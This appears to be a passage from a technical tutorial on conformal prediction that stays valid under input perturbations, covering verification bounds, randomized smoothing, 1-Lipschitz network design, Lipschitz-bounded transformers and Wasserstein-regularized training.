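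The choice of lines affects how tight the bounds are. The network 2·ReLU(x) − x also computes the absolute value, so its true minimum is 0. With a = 1, the lower line is x, which only proves that the output is at least −1. With a = ½, the lower line is 0, which gives the exact minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier then splits the region if the bounds are still inconclusive and tries again on each piece. Splitting at 0 makes the ReLU a straight line on each side, so the bounds become exact. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

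VRCP can use the bounds either during calibration or on new inputs. In the first version, it replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on the score within ε, which raises the threshold, and new inputs need no verification. In the second, it keeps the ordinary threshold and uses a lower bound on each answer's score within ε of the new input, which works because the original input lies within ε of the altered one. Loose bounds make the sets larger, but both versions still guarantee coverage of 1−α. Both also work for any measure of distance that the verifier supports, such as the largest change to a single pixel.

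Verification takes a lot of computing. With α-CROWN, Jeary and colleagues needed about 0.5 seconds per image for a CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger CIFAR-100 network. At the slower rate, 4,500 calibration images take nine hours. For their largest network they used plain CROWN, which took 0.2 seconds per image. They expect exact verification to be infeasible for large networks and fast verification to give bounds too loose to be useful. Massena and colleagues could not apply VRCP to ImageNet. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), yet researchers still often start with MNIST's small images of digits because verification takes so much computing.

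### Averaging the score over noise

Randomized smoothing gives a known constant for any model, including a transformer, without examining its layers. It does so by changing the score. Take a score s between 0 and 1, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and define the smoothed score as

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( E[s(x + noise, y)] ),

where E is the average over the noise, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance of ε, the smoothed score changes by at most ε/σ, so k = 1/σ. The argument is as follows.

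1. Let p be the average score at x. The only other fact needed about s is that it lies between 0 and 1, so we look for the function in that range with average p whose average can rise most.
2. Moving the input by ε moves the whole cloud of noise by ε. The average rises most if the function is 1 where the move increases the noise density by the largest factor and 0 elsewhere. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the move. The worst function is therefore 0 up to some point in that direction and 1 beyond it.
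3. Along that direction the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the average to be p at x, the jump from 0 to 1 must be at −σΦ⁻¹(p), measured from x. After the move, the noisy input lies beyond the jump with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).
4. Applying Φ⁻¹ shows that the smoothed score has risen by exactly ε/σ, and no other function can do worse. The same argument applied to 1 − s limits how far it can fall.

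With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, ε/σ is 0.5. An average score of 0.5 can then rise to at most 0.69, and an average of 0.1 to at most 0.22.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed score, so the user needs that score both for calibration and for new inputs. A larger σ lowers k, but the network then has to classify noisier images. If the noise hides what an image shows, right and wrong answers get similar scores, and the prediction sets grow even though k is small.

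### Correcting for sampling error

No one can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so the user runs the model on N noisy copies of each input and averages the scores. Gendler and colleagues introduced smoothing to conformal prediction in 2021 with RSCP, which adds ε/σ to the threshold. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, point out that RSCP treats the sample averages as exact. The true average can rise by at most ε/σ, but a sample average can rise further by chance, so RSCP's guarantee isn't valid in practice.

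Putting an error margin around every average fixes the problem only if all the margins hold at once, because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set. If each of 10,000 margins holds independently with probability 0.999, they all hold with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005.

The method of Yan and colleagues, RSCP+, treats the sample average itself as the score. Sample averages for calibration examples and an unaltered new example are exchangeable, so the threshold q needs no correction for sampling. Only the new example needs error margins, one before the alteration and one after it. The rule is to admit an answer if its sample average is at most

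Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b, where b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ).

Each margin fails with probability at most β, so the method computes q for coverage of 1−α+2β instead of 1−α. The table shows how the margins affect a threshold of q = 0.8 when ε/σ = 0.5 and β = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, N | Margin, b | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 1.09 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.96 |
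| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.94 |
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.91 |

The scores never exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 or more admits every label. RSCP+ alone returned every label on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with 256 copies. Yan and colleagues therefore transform the score before smoothing so that fewer scores lie just above the threshold. This reduced the average CIFAR-10 prediction set to 2.29 labels with 256 copies and 1.82 with 4,096.

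Later methods use the noisy scores more efficiently. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) introduced CAS, which uses the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only their average. Suppose an input has an average score of 0.5 and ε/σ is again 0.5. If we know only the average, it could rise to 0.69. But if we also know that every noisy score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the average can't rise above 0.6. CAS corrects for sampling error on the calibration examples instead of on every new input, which is faster and gives smaller sets. It still needs many noisy copies, and its sets grow considerably with fewer than about 2,000.

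*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces each noisy score to a pass or a fail. Its method, BinCP, fixes a share such as 60% and calibrates a cutoff so that, with probability at least 1−α, the true answer passes, meaning it scores below the cutoff, on at least 60% of noisy copies. If the input moves by half of σ, this share can fall from 60% to no lower than about 40% (Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5)). The guarantee therefore still holds if the prediction set includes every answer that passes on at least 40% of copies. This lower bound is the same for every example, so it is calculated only once, and the original score no longer needs to lie between 0 and 1.

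Passes and fails also allow tighter error margins, because the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. If an answer passes on all 150 copies, the true share of passes is at least 95.5% with 99.9% confidence, by the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit. The margin b used in RSCP+ would give a lower limit of only 84.8%. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski get small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies, where earlier methods needed around 10,000.

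A single noisy copy can be enough if the bound applies to the coverage of the whole procedure instead of to individual scores, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) show in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*. Coverage is a probability over the noise, so the same formula limits how far it can fall. If ε/σ = 0.5, calibrating on noisy inputs for 96.3% coverage guarantees at least 90% after the move, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.963) − 0.5) is 0.90. The method needs no sampling correction because it doesn't average over samples.

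### Estimates from data

The simplest way to estimate k is to compare scores at nearby inputs, divide each difference in score by the distance between the inputs, and take the largest ratio. No ratio can exceed k, so any error is an underestimate, which makes the guaranteed coverage too high.

The error can be large when there are many inputs. For a linear score on the previous section's colour photograph of 150,528 numbers, the slope in a random direction is typically √150,528, or about 388, times smaller than in the steepest direction. Following the gradient finds steeper slopes but still gives only a lower bound on k. The gap between this and an upper bound from LipSDP is the most that either could be off by.

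Steep regions may also be rare. In one of the previous section's examples, k had to be at least 4 because of one input in a hundred. There is a 37% chance that 100 random inputs include none of these. The estimate of k would then be at most 0.2, since a move of 0.05 raises the other scores by at most 0.01.

In *CalPro*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use a local estimate of this kind for predicted protein structures. They compute the constant, L, from differences between scores in the calibration data and treat it as valid wherever calibration data occur. Their coverage bound subtracts L·ε and a term for the complexity of the model. But a shift can move examples to places with no calibration data, where L does not limit how much scores can change.

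A more basic fault is that the formula's bound depends on the units of the score. L·ε is a change in score, here a length in ångströms, while coverage is a probability. A valid bound has to count the scores within L·ε of the threshold, as in the previous section. Shihab and colleagues report that their bound rose from 0.82 to 0.88 as the calibration set grew, close to the measured coverage of 0.83 to 0.89. This supports the bound for one type of shift, from X-ray to cryo-electron microscopy, but doesn't prove that the bound always holds.

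Measured changes in a network's outputs can give a guarantee if the claim is narrower. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) apply six mild alterations to each image, such as a 2° rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and record how far the network's raw outputs move. The predicted label can change only if the top output's lead over the runner-up is at most √2 times this movement. They use the usual conformal rule to choose a high quantile of the movements on calibration images, and certify a new image if its lead exceeds √2 times that quantile. The probability that an image is certified and still changes its label is at most a chosen level. This method requires neither k nor labels.

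The guarantee held in all 84 of their runs. The highest rate they observed was 0.3%, against a permitted 5%. The method certified 23% of images on average, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

The same idea works for coverage. Apply the alterations to n labelled examples from P, record the largest rise in each true answer's score, and let r be the ⌈(n+1)(1−ρ)⌉-th smallest rise. A new example's score then rises by more than r with probability at most ρ, so on average over calibration samples

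coverage after the alterations ≥ F_P(q − r) − ρ.

This is the bound from ε and ρ with r in place of kε. It avoids relying on distances between images, which poorly predict how much the network's output changes. In Kalita and Singh's measurements, JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images half as far as a change in brightness did, but it changed 21.7% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change. Someone who has labelled examples and knows the alterations can also apply them and count how many prediction sets still contain the true answer.

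However, these guarantees cover only the measured alterations, and only on images like those in the calibration set. When Kalita and Singh tested corrupted CIFAR-10 images with a limit set on clean ones, the method certified less than 1% of them. None of those images changed its label, but the guarantee no longer applied.

An attacker can also search for a direction that does more damage than random noise. Kalita and Singh's Gaussian noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image and changed about 6% of predicted labels. On a different group of CIFAR-10 networks, an attack of length at most 0.87 succeeded on 98% of images. Measuring r with the noise would badly underestimate the effect of such an attack.

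## Training a network with a small Lipschitz constant, and the cost in accuracy

For most trained networks, the available upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are too loose to give a useful guarantee. The alternative is to build a 1-Lipschitz network, made of layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network then never increases that distance either, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 throughout training.

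The choice of k = 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying the outputs by a constant changes k without changing the prediction sets. With k fixed and the bound on it close to its true value, training can strengthen the coverage guarantee by moving scores away from the threshold.

### Weights that preserve distance

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretch factors for a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the matrix's norm. In the previous section's three-layer example, the first layer had singular values of 3 and 1.

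The simplest remedy, spectral normalization, divides the weights by their norm. The singular values become 1 and 1/3, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it also shrinks inputs along one direction to a third of their length. Ten such layers could shrink them by a factor of 59,049. The network's output would then barely depend on that direction, and the gradients would shrink just as much during backpropagation.

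The singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1, so the matrix rotates or reflects its input and leaves every distance unchanged. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and multiplying the layers' norms gives this value rather than an overestimate.

Keeping the weights orthogonal takes extra work, because an ordinary training step changes each weight freely. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three approaches:

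- Add a penalty to the loss that grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality. The weights end up close to orthogonal, but the constant can slightly exceed 1.
- Store an unrestricted matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it at every step. One method repeatedly replaces the matrix A with A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)), where I is the identity matrix and Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Each singular value σ becomes σ(3 − σ²)/2, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.
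- Start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at every step, instead of adding a correction to it. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights never leave the permitted set.

Image networks also use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Many designs use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into one matrix per frequency, and then constrain each matrix. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids convolutions. A convolution that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the edges of the image preserves all distances only if its grid has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the channel and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

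Numerical errors can invalidate the guarantee. Spectral normalization usually estimates the norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the network's constant could be 1.22 instead of 1. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust within a distance of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

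### Activations that preserve distance

ReLU units lose information by turning negative numbers into zero. The previous section's network for the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), had two weight matrices, each with norm √2. Dividing each matrix by √2 makes both layers 1-Lipschitz, but the output is then |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

The GroupSort activation sorts numbers within small groups. Its most common version, GroupSort2, replaces each pair of numbers with the larger followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so a vector keeps its length. With GroupSort2, a 1-Lipschitz network can compute the absolute value at full slope:

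1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x.
2. GroupSort2 turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced GroupSort in 2019 and proved that networks built with it can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. According to Brau and colleagues, it is still unknown whether this holds for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers need.

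### Residual connections and the last layer

Deep networks usually add each block's input to its output, giving x + block(x). If the block is 1-Lipschitz, this sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, and a stack of ten such blocks can have a constant of 1,024. A weighted average, (1−a)x + a·block(x) with a between 0 and 1, keeps the constant at 1 or less. Massena and colleagues let their ImageNet network learn how to mix input and output within this constraint.

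Another type of block computes x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), where W is a weight matrix with norm ‖W‖ and b is an offset. For a single number with W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. ReLU alone has slope 0 for negative x, but the residual connection adds x, which makes the slope 1 there. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

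The last layer produces one raw output for each class. If its weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, the full list of outputs is 1-Lipschitz, and the difference between any two outputs changes by at most √2 per unit of distance. Massena and colleagues instead limit the length of each row of the matrix, which makes each output 1-Lipschitz separately. This looser constraint is enough for their score, which depends only on the raw output for the answer being scored. But it allows the difference between two outputs to change by as much as 2 per unit of distance, as it does for the outputs x and −x.

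### Why nearby classes get small leads

A fixed Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's outputs can differ between two similar inputs. Suppose two inputs x and x′, one from class A and one from class B, are a distance d apart, and the network scores the correct class higher for both.

1. Each raw output changes by at most d between x and x′, so the difference f_A − f_B changes by at most 2d.
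2. At x this difference is A's lead over B, and at x′ it is minus B's lead over A. The total change is therefore the sum of the two leads.
3. The two leads add up to at most 2d, so they average at most d. If the list of outputs is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, they average at most d/√2.

For two photographs 0.5 apart, the average lead is at most 0.5. With two classes, a softmax turns a lead of 0.5 into a probability of 0.62. With ten classes, a label that leads each of the other nine by 0.5 gets a probability of only 0.15.

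An unconstrained network can have far larger leads than a 1-Lipschitz network, but a small change to the input may erase them. Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the true label's lead was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. The 1-Lipschitz network's label was guaranteed not to change up to a distance of 0.24, which requires a lead of only about 0.34.

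Cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the true labels, makes a 1-Lipschitz network look worse than it is because the network's leads are small. For the two photographs above, the average loss can't fall below 0.47, even if the network labels both correctly. An unconstrained network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues prove in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that such a network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the training loss approaches zero. In their test on MNIST, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

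### Any boundary is possible

A classifier can be accurate even when its leads are small. Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce the decisions of essentially any classifier, because the constraint limits how steeply the function can rise but not the shape of the decision boundary. With two classes, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of the boundary between them, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by ε changes f(x) by at most ε, so f is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the same class as the original classifier.

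If there is a gap between the classes, some 1-Lipschitz network makes no errors. Béthune and colleagues tested this on a hard case by giving the CIFAR-100 images random labels. Their 1-Lipschitz network learned 99.96% of these labels.

The argument doesn't extend to numerical answers, because the output must then match the answer itself and not just its sign. If true prices rise by £4,000 per square metre, a model whose output changes by at most £1 per square metre can't fit them. Multiplying the output by 4,000 solves this but also raises the Lipschitz constant k to 4,000.

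The argument also shows only that a suitable network exists. Training still has to find one from a limited number of examples, and its boundary has to be right for new images too. Learning random labels is evidence that a network can memorise its training data, but not that it will classify new data well.

### How the loss sets the trade-off

The choice of loss determines how much accuracy a network gives up for larger leads. In cross-entropy, a temperature τ controls this by multiplying the raw outputs before the softmax. With τ = 10 and two classes, a lead of 0.5 becomes 5, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.993. Correctly classified examples then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the errors. With τ close to zero, the loss falls at nearly the same rate for every example as its lead grows, so widening a large lead counts nearly as much as correcting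 an error.

Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default temperature, τ = 1, for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. A small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen loss. Some authors divide the logits by the temperature instead of multiplying, so their high temperatures favour large margins.

The hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein (HKR) loss controls the trade-off with two numbers. For two classes, with y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other, it is

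loss = −y·f(x) + λ·max(0, m − y·f(x)).

The first term rewards outputs that are far apart for the two classes. Its name comes from a theorem: the largest possible difference between the average outputs of a 1-Lipschitz function on two distributions equals the W₁ distance between them. The second term, the hinge, penalises every example whose output is on the wrong side of zero or less than the margin m on the right side. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. (Papers usually write α for this weight, which here denotes the permitted error rate.)

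The first term alone can produce a poor classifier. In the following example, the inputs lie at four points on a line.

| Position | Class | Share of its class | Output with the largest average difference | Output with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | 40% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A | 40% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 60% | −1.5 | −0.5 |

If positive outputs mean class A and the classes are equally common, the function in the fourth column misclassifies 40% of the examples. Adding a constant to every output can reduce this only to 20%. But its average outputs for the two classes differ by 1.4, compared with 1 for the last column. Béthune and colleagues prove that the error rate of a function like the one in the fourth column can come arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes don't overlap.

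The hinge term can reverse the ranking. With m = 0.5, the last column has the lower loss when λ is greater than 0.5. With m = 1, the points are too close together for any 1-Lipschitz function to reach the margin everywhere, and λ must be greater than 2 for the last column to have the lower loss. Raising the margin without raising λ therefore favours wide leads on most examples over correct labels on the hard ones.

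### A worked recipe

Massena and colleagues combine most of these parts in a network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). The network starts with a convolution, followed by four stages of residual blocks, which increase the number of channels from 64 to 512. It then averages over the image, and the last layer makes each output 1-Lipschitz. They train the network with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001.

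| Dataset | Margin | Temperature | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 5 | 130 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 5 | 220 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.3 | 5 | 80 |

The loss is a multiclass version of HKR from the software library deel-torchlip. Raising its temperature gives more weight to the wrong class with the highest output, which is a different role from that of τ in cross-entropy. The library multiplies the hinge term by a factor between 0 and 1 and the other term by 1 minus that factor. Massena and colleagues set the factor to 0.975, which gives the hinge term 39 times the weight of the other term.

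The constraint makes training somewhat slower. In a test with two convolutions and a linear layer, using constrained layers added 20.3% to the training time with batches of 1,024 images and 10.3% with batches of 2,048. The extra work per batch depends only on the weights, so doubling the batch size roughly halves the percentage slowdown. Batches of 256 images would therefore add about 80% in this small network. The full TinyImageNet network took 9.6% longer to train than the same network without the constraint. After training, the user can usually save the network as an ordinary one, which makes predictions at the usual speed.

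Massena and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 that classified 72.6% of images correctly and whose ordinary prediction sets contained 2.07 labels on average. An unconstrained ResNet50 averaged only 1.09 labels per set at 90% coverage with a softmax score, or 1.14 with their sigmoid score. These figures come from separate experiments with different networks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the constraint alone. Another of their 1-Lipschitz networks averaged 1.72 labels even after they enlarged its sets to withstand perturbations of up to 0.03, so its ordinary sets must have been smaller.

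The network's accuracy of 72.6% largely explains the larger sets. A set that contains only the top label covers the true answer as often as the classifier is right, so reaching 90% coverage with one label per image requires at least 90% accuracy.

### Accuracy in larger networks

1-Lipschitz networks have since passed this level on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually report both clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly with a lead large enough to guarantee the same label within a distance ε. If a system returned only the top label, its coverage after any perturbation of up to ε would be at least the certified accuracy.

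Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier designs, including BRONet, a 2025 network that uses Fourier transforms. The table gives certified accuracy for ε = 36/255, or about 0.14. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
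| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

An ordinary ResNet-56 reaches about 93% on CIFAR-10 with fewer than a million parameters, and the best large networks exceed 99%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters reaches between 76% and 81%, depending on how it is trained, and the best networks exceed 90%. LipNeXt is now about as accurate as a small ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but it uses several hundred times as many parameters and also requires generated images. On ImageNet, its accuracy is still about 20 percentage points below that of ResNet-50, which has one seventy-fifth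 as many parameters.

The results support the claim that the loss sets the trade-off. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter network on ImageNet for robustness within 0.14, its clean accuracy was 57.0%. Training for robustness within 1 gave a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that distance. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 network AOL has a clean accuracy of only 71.6% but certifies 49.0% of images within 0.42, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt.

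Accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging it from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy within 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network can represent the right boundary, but it needs many more examples to learn a boundary that also stays far from the data.

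Larger networks help too, especially wider ones. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy within a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a network of intermediate width four times as deep raised clean accuracy only from 45.8% to 47.5% and certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

Training at this scale is feasible because LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices with small rotations. Computing a rotation exactly is slow, but a few matrix multiplications closely approximate a small one, and an exact correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error. One pass through ImageNet takes 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter network on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Part of the speed comes from low-precision arithmetic, but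 Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the calculation.

### Language models

Language models are harder to constrain because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with a finite bound at every step. They made four main changes:

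- Each residual connection is a weighted average, in which the block has a weight of 1/N in a network with N layers.
- Attention divides the products between items by d, the length of the vectors, instead of the usual √d. This makes attention 1-Lipschitz when the items have a norm of at most 1.
- The network has no layer normalization, a step that rescales each item to a standard size and has no limit on its slope.
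- After every training step, the method limits the norm of each weight matrix.

They tested this on a 145-million-parameter model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text.

| Limit on each matrix's norm | Bound on k | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
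| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model loses almost half its accuracy when its Lipschitz bound is 10. A model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matches the ordinary model when trained on four times as much data, but a bound that large guarantees nothing about any real perturbation. The bound becomes this large because each layer multiplies it. A block with two matrices of norm 8 can have a Lipschitz constant above 50, and the constant for attention increases with the size of its inputs, which can grow from layer to layer.

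The true constant may be far below 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but a coverage guarantee needs a proven bound. A much smaller model, trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2, had a lower loss on new text than a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

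The choice of optimiser had a large effect on the Lipschitz bound in these experiments. Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, keeps the norm of each update at or below the learning rate. If training also shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at each step, their norm can't grow beyond the point where the shrinkage cancels the update. On CIFAR-10, a simple network trained with Muon and a limit on its weights had a bound of 15.2, while one trained with AdamW had a bound of 7,619 at the same accuracy of 45%. Rescaling alone could produce such a difference, but the Muon network also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

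For text, a small k also has to be paired with a suitable measure of distance. Replacing a word makes the model's numerical input jump, and a limit on the size of that jump is a poor guide to how much the wording can change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore measure distance by the number of edits to the text. Brau and colleagues explain that a single run of the network is then enough to certify how many edits can be made without changing a text classifier's answer.

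Later work on transformers follows two lines. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a design that is provably 1-Lipschitz in the item being processed when the surrounding text, of any length, is fixed. The design also has a finite Lipschitz constant for changes in the surrounding text.

The other line of work limits the weights mainly to make training large models more stable. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) lists several such methods, and *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) tests one on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Limits on individual matrices don't give a useful bound for the whole network unless attention and the residual connections also change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

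## Training with a penalty on changes in the score distribution

A 1-Lipschitz network limits the effect of every small change to its input, including changes that never occur in practice, and this reduces accuracy. If labelled data from several places or periods are available, training can instead target the differences between these datasets. The usual method is to add a loss term that grows when a shift changes the score distribution.

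### Several sources and an unknown mixture

Xu and colleagues developed Wasserstein-regularized conformal prediction (WR-CP) for numerical answers and several training sources, such as ten stretches of road. The test data are a mixture of the same sources in unknown proportions, and the calibration set is a sample from all of them. WR-CP trains the network to minimise

Σ (prediction loss on source i) + β · Σ W₁(weighted calibration scores, scores on source i),

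where both sums run over the sources and β sets the strength of the penalty.

1. Estimate the density of the inputs in each source and in the calibration set. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell curve on every example and adding up the curves.
2. On each pass through the data, compute the scores of the calibration examples and of every source's training examples with the current network.
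3. For each source, weight the calibration scores by the ratio of the source's input density to the calibration set's.
4. Find the W₁ distance between the weighted calibration scores and the source's own scores. Gradient descent can reduce this distance.
5. Update the network and repeat from step 2.
6. After training, estimate the density of the unlabelled test inputs, weight the calibration scores to match, and take the threshold q from them.

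With β = 0, this is ordinary likelihood-ratio weighting.

After the weighting in step 3, the calibration examples have the same mix of inputs as source i, but the relation between input and answer is still that of the pooled data. If the density estimates are accurate, any remaining difference in the scores comes from a difference in this relation. The penalty then acts only on concept shift, which weighting can't correct.

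Without the weights, the penalty would have to remove the effect of covariate shift too, which would reduce accuracy further. Xu and colleagues tested this with an 80% coverage target. Dropping the weights from both training and prediction reduced the average coverage gap slightly, from 3.1 to 2.3 percentage points, but the sets were 28% smaller with the weights than without them.

Training doesn't require knowing the proportions in which the sources are mixed at test time. If the weights are accurate, the W₁ distance for a mixture is at most the average of the sources' distances, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Reducing the distance for every source lowers this bound for every mixture.

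### How the penalty changes the predictions

Suppose three towns have the same kinds of flat, and the model's inputs don't include the town. For one kind of flat, prices are spread evenly within £10,000 of £200,000 in towns A and B, and within £10,000 of £260,000 in town C. The table shows the prediction that minimises the squared error plus the penalty, with prices in thousands of pounds and a 60% coverage target.

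| β | Prediction | Threshold q | Coverage in A and B | Coverage in C | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 28 | 90% | 0% | 56 |
| 9 | 224 | 30 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 22.5 or more | 230 | 32 | 60% | 60% | 64 |

Without the penalty, the model predicts the average price, and coverage would be zero if all the test data came from town C. The penalty moves the prediction towards C until the errors are equally large in all three towns. Coverage is then 60% for every mixture of the towns, but the errors in A and B are larger than without the penalty.

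A worst-case method keeps the original model and uses the largest threshold that any source needs on its own. Town C needs a threshold of 42 for 60% coverage, so every interval is 84 wide and coverage in A and B is 100%. This also keeps coverage at 60% or more for every mixture, but with wider intervals than WR-CP needs here.

Intervals can narrow even when errors grow. In this example, raising β from 0 to 22.5 at a 90% target narrows the intervals from 88 to 76, because the threshold no longer has to be as high as the largest errors in C.

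### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues used the six regression datasets from their comparison of distances. They split the airfoil data into three sources by sound frequency and altered the target values to create concept shift. The traffic datasets each had ten road segments as sources, and the epidemic datasets had ten regions. The test sets were random mixtures of the sources. Every method used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

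Over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, WR-CP reduced the average coverage gap to 3.2 percentage points. Its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of the worst-case method, but always larger than those of ordinary or weighted conformal prediction. The gap includes both overcoverage and undercoverage, so coverage on a particular test set could still be below its target.

These results also depend on choosing β well. At an 80% target, Xu and colleagues set β between 4.5 and 20, depending on the dataset. At a 10% target, values between 1 and 6 were enough. Making the small scores agree across sources reduces accuracy only slightly, so training does this first. A high coverage target depends on the large scores, and making those agree takes a stronger penalty and reduces accuracy more. When they varied β on each dataset, smaller gaps came with larger sets, so a user has to choose a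 balance between the two.

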